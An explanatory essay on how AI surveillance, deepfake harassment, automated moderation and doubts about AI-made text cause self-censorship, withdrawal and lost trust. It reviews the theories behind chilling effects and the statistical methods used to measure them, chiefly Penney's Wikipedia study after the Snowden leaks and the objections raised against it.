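# Measuring the chilling effects of AI: self-censorship, withdrawal and lost trust

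## What chilling effects are and how AI causes them

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back or change lawful speech or action because they perceive a threat of harm if they go ahead. The threat can be prosecution, a lost job or a wave of abuse, and it can come from a state, a company or strangers online. The idea became prominent in the 1950s and 1960s, when the US Supreme Court struck down anti-communist laws that discouraged constitutionally protected speech, as the legal scholar Jonathon Penney recounts in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (2025), the introduction to his book *Chilling Effects*. Social scientists have since used the term for the behaviour itself, including where no law forbids anything. Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause chilling effects by making it cheaper to watch people, attack them, filter what they write and fake what they see.

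### The case of Derrick Ingram

One of Penney's examples is Derrick Ingram, a 28-year-old who helped lead New York's protests after the police murder of George Floyd in 2020. At a demonstration that June, he shouted through a megaphone near an officer, who said it had hurt her hearing. On 7 August, more than 50 officers surrounded his apartment for about five hours, with dogs and helicopters. One officer held a printout from the department's Facial Identification Section with a photo that seemed to come from Ingram's Instagram page, according to Gothamist's *NYPD Used Facial Recognition Technology In Siege*. The police confirmed that they had used facial recognition, software that compares a face in one image with many faces in a database. They did not explain what part it played in finding him. Ingram turned himself in the next day, Moguldom reported, and the criminal case against him was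 eventually dismissed.

Penney writes that Ingram afterwards toned down his protesting, stayed away from social events and turned down what he called a dream job. Ingram's own account is more mixed. In the Amnesty International Canada podcast episode *Facial Recognition and Policing Protesters*, he described nightmares and burnout, but also said that the siege had made him "a lot more calm and strategic" as an organiser. Though he scaled back, he kept the apartment, sued the police in 2021 and joined the advisory board of a group that campaigns against surveillance.

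Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 because facial recognition had wrongly identified him. That is a direct injury, with a victim, a date and an event that a court can examine. Ingram suffered direct injuries too, in the siege itself and the nightmares that followed. The chill, by contrast, consists of the lawful things he then stopped doing, along with whatever onlookers stopped doing. Ingram estimated that about 10,000 people were watching his livestream at one point. A couple of hundred protesters came to the building to support him, so the police action drew some people out. Others may have decided to stay at home next time, and nobody knows how many. The podcast's host, Daniella Barreto, had organised Black Lives Matter protests in Vancouver. She said she no longer did frontline organising, "pretty much" because of the chill of police monitoring.

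The word "lawful" matters here because the city maintains that Ingram assaulted the officer with the megaphone. The siege had a chilling effect if it discouraged people from organising marches or posting photos from them, whereas discouraging people from shouting into an officer's ear would be ordinary deterrence.

### Self-censorship, withdrawal and lowered trust

Self-censorship means holding back or softening something one would otherwise have said, searched for or published. Withdrawal means leaving a platform, profession, protest or debate altogether. Penney describes how the novelist Stephanie Feldman did both. Someone impersonated her on Twitter as a feminist who wanted white men dead, and she then received threats every day for months. She began to censor her writing, then left social media, and became too frightened to promote a book she had edited. The impersonator needed only a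 photo and a login, and no AI was involved. People were already doing by hand most of what AI now does to cause self-censorship and withdrawal.

Lowered trust is a change in what people believe. They come to doubt each other, or what they see and hear. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI in surveillance*, Daragh Murray, who interviews people living under surveillance, describes an erosion of trust within friendships and communities and a reluctance to take part in politics. An activist who suspects a friend of passing on messages may be wrong, but the suspicion still harms the friendship. Similarly, someone who knows that software can produce a convincing fake video may dismiss a genuine one.

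This is why lowered trust belongs with self-censorship and withdrawal. In each case people react to the possibility of a harm, and not only to its occurrence. One wrongful arrest, or one well-publicised fake, can change the behaviour of a great many people to whom nothing has happened. (Doubt is often sensible, of course. A viewer who disbelieves a fake has lost nothing.)

### Four routes from AI to chill

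**AI surveillance.** Police could always look at a face in a crowd or read a pamphlet, but they lacked the staff to do it for everybody. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. Penney and the security technologist Bruce Schneier write in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) that software now does the reading and interpreting that once required human analysts. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), state surveillance systems already include ordinary chatbot abilities, such as sorting texts by topic or judging their tone.

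New York police have run facial recognition searches on slight grounds. After a five-year lawsuit, Amnesty International and a local privacy group obtained more than 2,700 police records. On New Year's Eve 2019, officers used facial recognition on people who had posted that the party in Times Square was "da BOMB", according to Amnesty International's *USA* (2025). The following June, they used it to identify a protester who had written "cops should die". Both groups want a ban on the technology and chose examples that support one. The records also cover only what the police did, so they don't show how New Yorkers responded.

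**AI used to attack.** The threat here comes from other people, who use AI to make sexual deepfakes (fabricated images or videos of a real person) or to automate harassment. In late 2025, UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, and its partners surveyed more than 640 women in public-facing roles in 119 countries (Euronews, *Virtual rape, AI and deepfakes are silencing women in public life*, 2026). Six per cent said they had been victims of deepfakes, and 41 per cent said they censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse (UN Women, *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020*, 2026).

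The gap between those two numbers can't be attributed to fear of deepfakes alone, because many of the women had met other kinds of abuse, and the 41 per cent were describing their response to abuse in general. Almost a quarter reported some form of AI-assisted violence, according to Media Rights Agenda's *New Global Report Warns of Growing AI-Driven Online Violence Against Women Journalists*. These figures don't show whether AI's share of the self-censorship is large or small.

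**AI that restricts speech.** Platforms and governments use software to remove posts, and chatbots refuse some requests. Removing a post is censorship, and refusing a request is a direct restriction. The chilling effect comes afterwards, when the user rewords or never writes the next post, or doesn't bother to ask the chatbot a lawful question. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* describes Russia's Oculus project, which uses automated text detection both to suppress online content and to monitor the people who share it. This gives people two reasons to hold back, which makes it harder to tell which one influenced them.

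**AI makes fakes plausible.** Once machines can produce convincing text, images and voices, people also suspect genuine work. In November 2025 Hachette published Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* in Britain. Readers on social media questioned whether a machine had written it, and after a review Hachette withdrew the book and cancelled the American edition, as net.wars' *Fault lines* recounts. Ballard denied using AI herself and said that an acquaintance she had hired to edit an earlier version had done so. This is at best a partial example of a chilling effect, because some AI was used, by Ballard's own account, and nobody has shown that other novelists changed how they write. But it does show how a chilling effect can arise. Even professionals cannot reliably identify machine prose from a short passage, so honest writers also have reason to fear an accusation.

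### The causal chain

All four routes follow the same sequence: a system exists, people learn of it, they perceive a threat, they change their behaviour, and many small changes add up.

Moritz Büchi, Noemi Festic and Michael Latzer worked out the middle of this sequence for one kind of threat in *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (2022). Dataveillance is the automated, continuous collection and analysis of the digital traces people leave. In their model, a stronger sense of being under dataveillance leads a person to think bad outcomes more likely. The person's attitude to communicating online then becomes less favourable, and the intention to do it weakens. (Rival theories explain the step from threat to behaviour differently, and Penney's gives more weight to conformity than to calculation.)

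Each step can fail. The New York police ran their search over the Times Square posts in 2019, but the records came out only in 2025, and a search cannot chill people who do not know about it. A rumour of a system that does not exist can still chill people. Researchers therefore study what makes people notice data collection, as Odermatt, Festic and colleagues (2025) do in *Triggers of a Sense of Dataveillance*. People may also know about a camera but see no threat in it, or see the threat and defy it, as the crowd outside Ingram's building did. Penney accepts that tracking will embolden some protesters.

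Daoust Braun and colleagues (2026) note that effect sizes in this field tend to be small, but small changes in behaviour can add up across a population. Suppose each of a city's 100,000 residents has a 5 per cent chance of joining a protest, so turnout will be about 5,000. If the police then announce that they will scan faces, and everyone's chance drops to 4.5 per cent, about 500 fewer people will turn up. This change in the total is a population-level effect, and it can be considerable even when each resident's behaviour barely shifts.

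Larger claims rest on the same step. Rautenberg and Murray (2024), in *Making tangible the long-term harm linked to the chilling effects*, warn that AI surveillance could slowly drive people towards the mainstream. Penney and Schneier argue that same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana became acceptable only because a counterculture had first tried ways of living that most people condemned, and that social progress becomes impossible if surveillance stops such experiments. "Impossible" is too strong, because those changes made headway in a country where, as they mention, the FBI had been tapping telephones and opening mail to track alleged communists. They reply that AI surveillance has no real precedent. That may be right, but if so, history is little help in making a confident forecast in either direction.

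### Why chilling effects are hard to count

Chilling effects are hard to document because the outcome is something a person didn't do. Unlike a wrongful arrest, a skipped march or a search that someone decided against leaves no paperwork. Nobody reports it either. Residents of the invented city would not report being half a percentage point less likely to protest, and most could not say whether they were among the missing 500. Ingram's case did reach the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that people attribute to AI. *Activists Allege NYPD's Application of Facial Recognition Interfered with Right to Protest* lists Ingram, Black Lives Matter activists and even "democratic integrity" among the harmed parties, but it does not record what any of them stopped doing.

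A chilling effect is the gap between what people did and what they would have done without the AI system or threat. Penney uses a "but for" test: what would a person have said or done but for the awareness of surveillance? The hardest part of measuring a chilling effect is that this counterfactual never happened, so researchers have to estimate it.

Ingram's case shows how hard it is to isolate AI's effect, even for one well-documented person. He says he was burnt out before the 2020 protests began, and armed officers later besieged his home. They might have done so without any software, since an officer had identified him as the man with the megaphone, according to the criminal complaint that Gothamist described. To measure AI's effect, we would therefore have to compare that summer with one in which the police looked for him by older means, whether or not they found him. New York's protesters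 as a group also had other reasons to stay at home, including police violence, which can deter people from protesting even without cameras. In The Intercept (2023), a plaintiff in a lawsuit over police misconduct at the 2020 protests spoke of "the chill that has lain over the protest movement since".

Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual, so they use a baseline that should resemble it, usually the same population before the threat appeared or a similar population that never faced it. The comparison is more reliable when little else differs. In 2020, UNESCO found that 30 per cent of 625 women journalists censored themselves in response to online violence. The comparable figure in UN Women's 2025 survey was 45 per cent. Generative AI spread in those five years, but the platforms and the politics also changed, and the two surveys did not question the same women. The increase may well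 be real, but it is not an estimate of AI's effect.

Judges have often dismissed claims of chill as speculative, and the objection has some force when the evidence is one person's account of what they would otherwise have done. Penney addresses it by using aggregate data. He told Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, that researchers once had little choice but to rely on such accounts, but can now compare traffic to Wikipedia articles, or searches on Google, before and after an event that made a threat widely known. Researchers can use this data to detect a drop in readers without identifying any of them, but they still need an argument to show why those readers left.

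## Why people hold back, and when that is a harm

Someone who stops opening Wikipedia articles about terrorism may fear prosecution, dislike the thought of being watched, or worry about what other people would think. These motives produce different patterns of behaviour, so a researcher with a theory of the motive knows where to look for a chilling effect and what evidence would count against one. The motive also affects whether the restraint is a harm, because some of what people refrain from doing is no loss.

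### Fear of a legal mistake

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the first full account. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, started from the fact that courts make mistakes. Even people who know that their speech is lawful have to reckon with the chance that a court will decide otherwise. His argument amounts to a simple inequality. A person stays silent when

*p* × *C* > *V*

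where *p* is the chance of wrongful punishment as the speaker sees it, *C* is what the punishment would cost, and *V* is what speaking is worth to the speaker.

Suppose a blogger has written a true article about a corrupt mayor. Publishing it is worth $2,000 to her, and losing a libel case would cost her $50,000. Under a clear law, she puts the chance of a wrongful verdict at 2 per cent, so the expected cost is $1,000 and she publishes. The legislature then passes a vague law against "unfair" attacks on officials. She now puts the chance at 10 per cent, which raises the expected cost to $5,000, so she drops the article. A court that read the law properly would still clear her. Legal fees could silence her even if courts never erred. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the mayor sues, and a defence costs $30,000 win or lose, the expected cost of fees alone is $3,000, more than the article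 is worth to her.

Her readers might gain far more than $2,000 from the article, but she leaves their gain out of her calculation. This helps explain why Schauer thought legal mistakes that suppress good speech were worse than mistakes that allow bad speech. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 1964, when it rejected an Alabama libel rule that made critics of officials guarantee the truth of every factual claim. It said such critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". In the same year, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia recounts, it struck down loyalty oaths that Washington state required of its employees, because an honest employee could not tell what the oaths prohibited.

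If Schauer is right, people should hold back more as penalties grow, laws become vaguer and lawyers become more expensive. They should resume an activity after a clear ruling that it is legal, and there should be no chilling effect where nobody could imagine a legal penalty.

Jonathon Penney argues in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) that the evidence has already refuted this. He points to his finding that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics after June 2013, when Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Reading them was legal, and the press had reported no arrests for it. But Schauer's theory is about people who fear punishment for lawful acts, and one encyclopedia article is worth very little to most readers. If *V* is ten cents and landing on a watch list would cost $100,000, a perceived chance of one in 500,000 is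 enough to put a reader off.

Penney's other objection, that people seldom know the law and often do not weigh costs and benefits, is stronger. A review of research on criminal deterrence found "modest to negligible" effects. This is a problem for believers in chilling effects as well as for Schauer, because if the threat of prison hardly deters offenders, a vague statute may have little effect on bloggers. Law-abiding people may well be easier to frighten than offenders, but that needs separate evidence.

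### Fear of exposure and of isolation

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments collected far more data about people they did not suspect of anything. The legal scholar Daniel Solove extended the idea of chill to cover this. He argued that people hold back because somebody may learn something about them, and that the possibility of surveillance can inhibit them as much as surveillance itself. Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, divided privacy harm into objective harm, in which somebody uses information against a person, and subjective harm, the unwelcome feeling of being observed. Danielle Citron drew attention to private abusers, whose threats and exposure of intimate details can make their targets fear physical attack and stop speaking online.

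Chula Vista, a Californian border town, shows why such accounts are needed. Its emergency dispatchers have been able to send drones to incidents since 2018, and the drones have flown about 20,000 times. Some residents support the programme, but others say they feel "constantly watched" and are afraid to use their own backyards, according to *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*. Sitting in a backyard is clearly legal, so uncertainty about the law is unlikely to explain their fear.

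If the privacy accounts are right, chilling effects should depend on whether people believe someone is watching, and a company should be able to cause them as well as a state. The effects should be strongest for sensitive subjects such as health, sex and religion, and credible anonymity should reduce them even if the law stays the same. Anonymity would also reduce fear of punishment, so it is more informative to compare anonymous and identifiable people who face no plausible penalty either way.

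The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that people hold back because they fear isolation. In her theory of the spiral of silence (1974), people constantly gauge which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think theirs is losing ground keep quiet, which makes it look rarer than it is, so others who share it fall silent too. If 45 people in a hundred hold a view and 15 of them stop voicing it, listeners hear 30 voices against 55 and conclude that only about 35 per cent agree.

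This theory predicts that people who believe they are in the minority will go quiet, while the apparent majority carries on or gets louder. An experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff was broadly consistent with this: reminders of surveillance mainly deterred people whose views differed from the mainstream. In a Pew Research Center survey, 86 per cent of Americans were willing to discuss Snowden's revelations in person, but only 42 per cent of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about them. That gap fits the theory but doesn't firmly support it, because many people never post about politics, whatever they think the majority believes.

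### Conformity and what people say instead

Penney's own theory starts with uncertainty. When people do not know how to act and somebody may be watching, they do what they think others expect. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, a discussion of Penney's *Chilling Effects*, lists the four factors that he holds responsible:

- **Observation:** somebody may be watching.
- **Uncertainty:** it is unclear what is allowed or safe.
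- **Personal threat:** the threat singles out an individual.
- **Power and authority:** whoever makes the threat is able to act on it.

Chen compares the result to a queue at a bus stop. No law requires people to line up, but they do because others may scold them for pushing in.

The queue also illustrates Penney's most distinctive claim, that chill produces conforming behaviour as well as silence. An employee who knows that managers read the staff chat may drop her complaint about a new policy and post something enthusiastic instead. A researcher who counted complaints would miss the enthusiastic post. That post would also mislead everyone else about how popular the policy was, which might start a spiral of silence. Conformity can also make people more hostile. On a forum whose members expect each other to insult opponents, the same pressure produces insults, and Penney uses this to explain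 some of the polarisation on social media.

A theory that can explain silence, blandness, enthusiasm and abuse risks fitting any result. Researchers can make it testable by establishing the local norm first and then checking whether people move towards it when observed. Penney also predicts that the more personal the threat, the greater the chill. His 2017 survey supported this, since personal legal threats put people off more than a statute did. But Schauer would have expected the same, because someone who receives a letter with her name on it has good reason to raise her estimate of *p*. What people say in place of what they suppressed is better evidence for conformity, because fear of punishment can explain silence but needs further assumptions to explain enthusiasm.

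### Scandals, recovery and defiance

The theories so far explain little about how fear builds up or wears off. Büchi and colleagues address this for dataveillance using the theory of planned behaviour, a model from social psychology in which people's intentions depend on their attitude to an act, what they think others expect, and whether they feel able to do it. In their account, dataveillance mainly affects the attitude, and a data scandal can trigger the process.

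People can also have reasons to keep searching and posting. Daoust Braun and colleagues imagine Anna, who needs to search online to understand the politics she reads about, and Max, whose friends expect him to comment on their posts. Both sometimes hold back after hearing about data scandals, but a scandal may have little effect on Anna if her need is strong enough, or on Max if his friends are insistent enough.

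Büchi and colleagues expect most of the drop after a scandal to disappear quickly, and worry about the part that remains. Suppose a scandal cuts free communication from 100 to 80, and it then recovers to 98. After ten such scandals the normal level is 80, although each one looked like a passing scare. Scandals in quick succession do more damage, because each interrupts the recovery from the last. A survey every year or two could easily miss this jagged decline. Incomplete recovery is so far a hypothesis, and the paper itself cites evidence that interest in privacy after Snowden was short-lived. (In an experiment, Festic, Büchi and colleagues have since tested whether accounts of dataveillance make people hold back.)

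Some people respond to a threat by speaking more, which the psychologist Jack Brehm named reactance in 1966. People who feel that somebody is taking away a freedom want to exercise it, and this reaction should be strongest among those who value the freedom and think the restriction illegitimate. Reactance can hide a chilling effect. If ten nervous people stop posting about a protest and ten angry people start, the number of posts may not change, but the debate has lost its cautious participants. Averages are therefore a poor guide unless researchers also report how much individual responses vary. Other people keep their opinions but switch to another tool, such as an encrypted messaging app, which looks like silence to anyone studying only the platform they left.

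### A formal model of dissent

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) presents a mathematical model of both silence and defiance in a population facing an authority, which could be a government, an employer or a platform. Each person has an amount of dissent they would like to express, *d*, between 0 and 1, and a boldness, *b*, which is how strongly they prefer expressing it to avoiding punishment. The authority chooses its level of surveillance, *s*, from 0 to 1, the severity of its punishment, *k*, and its tolerance, *t*, the level of dissent below which it punishes nobody. It notices an act of dissent of size *a* with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*, so louder dissent is easier to spot.

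Suppose first that every offence it notices earns the same penalty. Somebody who would like to go beyond the tolerated level has two sensible options, which are to stop exactly at *t* or to speak in full and risk the penalty. Speaking in full is better when

*b*(*d* − *t*) > *k*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*]

The left side is what the person gains by not holding back, and the right side is the chance of detection times the penalty. This is Schauer's inequality reversed, except that here the punishment is not a mistake. With *b* = 2, *t* = 0.2, *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the two sides are equal at *d* = 0.6. People who want to express 0.2 or less do so in full. Those who want to express between 0.2 and 0.6 cut back to 0.2, and those who want to express more than 0.6 defy the authority.

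The pattern changes if the penalty grows with the offence. Suppose the penalty is *k* times the amount by which dissent exceeds the tolerance, with *k* = 2 and the other numbers as before. Everyone who wants to express dissent of up to 0.6 does so, because a small offence carries a modest risk of a small penalty. People who want to go further stop at 0.6. The proportional penalty therefore restrains the radicals instead of silencing the moderates, as the fixed penalty did. A researcher who interviewed only committed activists could find defiance under a fixed penalty and self-censorship under a proportional one, even if surveillance was the same.

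The main result is that, for any population, some policy silences everybody. Under that policy, the authority tolerates no dissent, sees everything and threatens a penalty that outweighs even the boldest person's wish to speak. If people believe the threat, nobody dissents and the authority never has to punish anyone. The count of arrests or banned accounts would then be zero in the most repressive society possible.

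Real authorities do not know how bold each person is, so Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that learns by trial and error in a population of 100,000. It starts with a moderate policy, changes one setting slightly at a time, and keeps the change if the combined burden of dissent and punishment falls. In the run they describe in detail, the authority first became more tolerant, because punishing most of the population was too great a burden. It then gradually tightened its rules, and people gave up a little more dissent each time. Once most people complied, it could threaten the rest with severe punishment without adding too much to its burden. But where people were bold enough on average and wanted a moderate amount of dissent, the authority almost never ended up suppressing dissent and instead tolerated nearly all of it.

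The authors infer that early, widespread defiance can deter an authority from going further. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it depends on what the model leaves out. In the model, people's boldness never changes, so repression doesn't make them angrier and a neighbour's silence doesn't make them more afraid. The authors cite several historical parallels, including Mao's Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, in which he invited criticism and then punished the critics. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so their fit does not test it.

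### When restraint is a harm

Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the software company Oracle, has said that "citizens will be on their best behavior" because of constant recording. Penney and Schneier quote him as evidence that such systems are meant to chill behaviour. But we sometimes want people to hold back. Nobody is harmed when someone decides not to send a death threat or publish a lie about a neighbour.

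Schauer therefore distinguished benign deterrence, which discourages what the law may properly punish, from invidious deterrence, which discourages speech that the constitution protects. This test doesn't require anyone to judge whether the lost speech was valuable, but it depends on the constitution protecting the speech it should. If a constitution let the government ban all criticism of the president, critics silenced by the ban would not count as chilled.

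Most rules also deter both kinds of speech at once. US courts deal with this through the overbreadth doctrine, which *Chill*, a Texas Law Review article, describes in detail. A court can strike down a law that prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate uses. By that standard, a rule that stops a thousand threats and ten jokes is probably acceptable, but not if the numbers are reversed. Cases in between are harder, and the article criticizes the Supreme Court for never explaining how much chill is too much.

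Restricting speech and leaving it unrestricted can both have a chilling effect. The legal scholar Helen Norton observes in an abstract on LexBlog that people say less when they fear the government, but also when they fear violence from another speaker. A law against online harassment may silence some harmless critics along with the harassers, but it may also allow the harassers' targets to speak again. Counting only the speech that such laws deter would make all of them look bad.

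Penney would judge a chill by its wider social effects, including whether it reinforces existing power. He objects that Schauer's theory provides few arguments against companies that claim to be chilled, and notes that in *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court cited chilling effects on corporate speakers when it struck down limits on election spending. His approach handles harassment better: discouraging a mob that has driven a novelist offline may well free more speech than it suppresses. But people who disagree about who is powerful will disagree about which chills are good, and a government could excuse silencing its opponents by calling them an elite. It would be safer to first estimate who falls silent under each policy, and about what, and then argue about whose speech matters more.

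Some restraint is simply prudent. Someone who leaves a diagnosis off social media gives up little and may avoid discrimination at work, while someone who is afraid to look up symptoms may miss out on treatment, unless a doctor or a library book can answer the question instead. The harm therefore depends partly on how valuable the abandoned activity was and whether the person found a substitute. Even when restraint is prudent, people would be better off without the threat they are guarding against.

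### The drift towards the mainstream

These tests all examine particular acts of restraint, but Rautenberg and Murray argue that the worst harm of AI surveillance may lie in their accumulation. A student might avoid reading about an unfamiliar religion, skip a fringe party's meeting and never ask an embarrassing question. Each omission matters little, but over many years they leave the student less room to work out what to believe and who to be. A society full of such people has fewer new ideas to choose from. The legal scholar Julie Cohen warned in 2000 that pervasive monitoring would push choices "toward the bland and the mainstream".

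Rautenberg and Murray argue that human rights law has no way to conceptualise this slow harm, and so no way to properly compare an AI tool's harms with its benefits. They consider three philosophical accounts of a good life. Aristotelian naturalism defines it by human flourishing, the life-satisfaction approach by how content people say they are, and the capabilities approach by what people are really able to do and be. They favour the capabilities approach, which is understandable, because people who have grown used to surveillance may say they are content even though there are opinions they no longer dare to explore. Rautenberg and Murray admit that turning capabilities into a workable assessment remains a challenge.

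A sceptic will say that a drift towards blandness is too vague to assess. Nobody can name the victims or say when the harm began, and almost any change in a culture could count as evidence for it. It is also not obvious that the drift is happening, since few people would describe political argument on social media as bland, despite the heavy surveillance there.

Defenders reply that the sceptic is asking for the wrong kind of proof. According to Computer Weekly, a 2026 United Nations report describes chilling effects as the product of a whole environment of surveillance and says that they "are not typical 'cause-and-effect' harms". InDepthNews' *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide* explains that the study behind the report drew on information from 84 states and other entities. That range of sources bears on how widespread the problem is, but not on how large it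 is in any one place. And even if an effect has no single cause, we need to be able to observe it before we can weigh it against, say, a fall in crime.

It is better to break the harm into parts that researchers can observe. In *The chilling effects of surveillance and human rights*, Murray, Fussey, Hove and colleagues (2024) used qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe to investigate how surveillance affects people's behaviour, including how they develop their identities. Researchers could also measure the range of subjects people search for, the variety of opinions they express, or how often they join unfamiliar groups.

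Penney's theory may also answer the point about social media. If people conform to their own group rather than to society, opinions should become more alike within each group, while the groups may move further apart. Researchers could test this prediction, but even if it were true, they would still have to rule out causes that don't involve fear, such as recommendation algorithms that show everyone in a group the same popular posts.

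## Studies of behaviour before and after an event

The best event for a before-and-after comparison is one that made a threat widely known on a particular date, as Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency (NSA) did in June 2013. Ordinary internet users had no warning of the leaks, so a sudden change in what people read or searched for that month may have been a reaction to them. Social scientists call this kind of study a natural experiment, because an outside event takes the place of random assignment. It can use records of what millions of people did, but other events in June 2013 may also have affected their behaviour.

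### A level and a slope

Comparing the average before an event with the average after it can mislead if behaviour was already changing. An interrupted time series therefore fits one straight line to the months before the event and another to the months after it. For the number of times people view an article in a month, *Y*, the equation is

*Y* = β₀ + β₁ × *time* + β₂ × *intervention* + β₃ × *postslope* + ε

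Here *time* counts the months since the study period began, *intervention* is 0 before the event and 1 after it, and *postslope* counts the months since the event. The last term, ε, is whatever the two lines fail to capture. The coefficients have these meanings:

- **β₀** is the level at the start.
- **β₁** is the monthly growth before the event.
- **β₂** is the sudden jump or drop at the event.
- **β₃** is the change in monthly growth afterwards.

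Suppose an article starts with 100 views a month and gains 2 every month for a year. A leak then makes the news, and the article gets 104 views that month instead of the expected 124. From then on it loses 1 view a month. β₀ is 100, β₁ is 2, β₂ is −20 and β₃ is −3, because the monthly change went from +2 to −1. Six months after the leak, the article gets 98 views instead of the 136 predicted by the earlier trend, so the estimated effect has grown to a loss of 38. Comparing the averages before and after the leak would have shown a fall of only 10, from 111 to 101.

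The counterfactual is the trend from before the event, extended past it. It is reliable only if that trend would have continued without the event and nothing else disturbed it at the same time.

### Wikipedia readers after Snowden

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, an article that shares its title with his later book, applied this equation to Wikipedia. To find articles that people might be nervous about opening, he took the "terrorism" keywords from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. These gave him 48 articles, including "dirty bomb", "suicide attack", "Iran" and "Nigeria". Readers opened them about 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014.

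Monthly views fell by 995,085 immediately after the leaks, about a third of May's total of 2.96 million. The trend did not change significantly, and views kept rising slowly from their new, lower level. But the article "Hamas" distorted these figures. It normally had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.22 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war. Without it, the immediate drop was 693,617 views, or 24 per cent, and the trend reversed. Views of the other 47 articles had been growing by 41,421 a month (β₁), but after the leaks they fell by 26,092 a month, a change of −67,513 (β₃).

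Penney took the reversal as evidence of a long-term, possibly permanent, chill. He had good reason to exclude the Hamas article, since the wars very probably caused its spikes. However, the second spike came in the study's second-to-last month, where it strongly influenced the later slope. The sudden drop appears whether or not the article is included, but the lasting decline appears only when it is excluded.

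### Comparison with an unaffected group

Wikipedia as a whole also lost readers that June. Views of all English-language articles fell by 15 per cent, and most of those articles have nothing to do with terrorism. Researchers can allow for general changes like this with a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one:

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (unaffected group after − unaffected group before)

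Suppose one city starts scanning faces at demonstrations, and average attendance falls from 1,000 to 800. In a similar city without scanners, it falls from 900 to 850, perhaps because of the weather. Subtracting the second fall (50) from the first (200) gives an estimated effect of 150 fewer people per demonstration. This assumes that attendance in both cities would have changed by the same amount without the scanners. Researchers usually check whether attendance in the two cities followed the same trend before the scanners were introduced. The estimate will be too small if people in the second city also stay at home because they have read about the scanners.

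Any internet user could have heard the Snowden story, so Penney compared articles instead of people. He drew some of his comparison groups from other categories on the same government list, such as domestic security agencies and infrastructure (for example, "bridge").

| Articles | Immediate drop | Statistically significant? | Monthly trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism (without "Hamas") | 24% | Yes | Turned from growth to decline |
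| The 30 most sensitive of these | 26% | Yes | Turned from growth to decline |
| Domestic security | 19% | No | No significant change |
| Infrastructure | 2% | No | Continued to decline |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes | Continued to grow |

The size of the chill depends heavily on the comparison group. The 30 most sensitive articles lost 24 percentage points more than the infrastructure articles, 11 more than Wikipedia as a whole, and only 7 more than the security articles. Penney also ran a version that corrects for similarity between neighbouring months. It left the drop for the sensitive articles at 25 per cent but shrank the one for the security articles to 7 per cent, widening the gap between them to 18 points. He stresses that the fall was significant for terrorism and not for security. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two drops of similar size can differ in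 significance.

If fear caused the drop, it should have been larger for more alarming subjects. Penney had 415 people online rate the topics for privacy sensitivity on a scale from 1 to 5. "Improvised explosive device" scored highest, at 2.86, while "Nigeria" scored 1.71. A rough calculation from his figures shows that views fell by about 23 per cent for the 17 articles left after removing the 30 most sensitive from the 47. The raters found nearly all of those 17 less sensitive. It is odd that readers avoided articles such as "Nigeria" almost as much as articles about bombs. Either people became wary of anything connected with terrorism, or much of the drop had another cause.

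### The Boston bombing and other objections

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's findings when it sued the NSA. The government hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine them. Penney and Salzberg were each working for one side, but they exchanged unusually detailed arguments and showed their calculations.

Salzberg's most damaging point, made in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), is that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the first leak. After two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon that April, people went to Wikipedia to read about explosives. "Ammonium nitrate" had 138,363 views that month, against an average of about 49,000 in March and May. Readership would have fallen as interest in the bombing faded, even without Snowden's leaks. Salzberg also called Penney inconsistent for removing the spikes from the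 Gaza wars but leaving in the effect of the Boston bombing, which raised the line before June and made the drop look bigger.

Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that views fell by only about 9 per cent from April to May, but by about 27 per cent from May to July. He also tested whether the data fitted a break in March, April or May better than one in June. A June break fitted best in 46 of 48 tests, and leaving out "ammonium nitrate" and "jihad", the two articles that Salzberg had called outliers, made no difference.

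The 48 tests are weaker evidence than their number suggests. As Salzberg pointed out, a third of them repeat others, because a model of total views is the same as a model of average views in different units. None of the tests compared a June break with a model that included the news. The June break was also sometimes only slightly better than the alternative. For the 23 most sensitive articles, a line with a June break accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in monthly views, and one with a May break for 57 per cent. Still, the Boston bombing alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 27 per cent after May, because the spike in views had already begun to fade by that month.

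School holidays may explain some of the drop. A Wikimedia employee testified that English Wikipedia has "a bit of a dip" in summer, when students are away. Penney saw no reason to expect many people to read about terrorism in spring but not in summer, though students writing essays on al-Qaeda might do so. His comparison groups partly address this objection, because students also look up other subjects. However, views of the infrastructure articles barely fell that June, while views of the security articles fell a good deal, so it is unclear which group better reflects the summer habits of people who read about terrorism.

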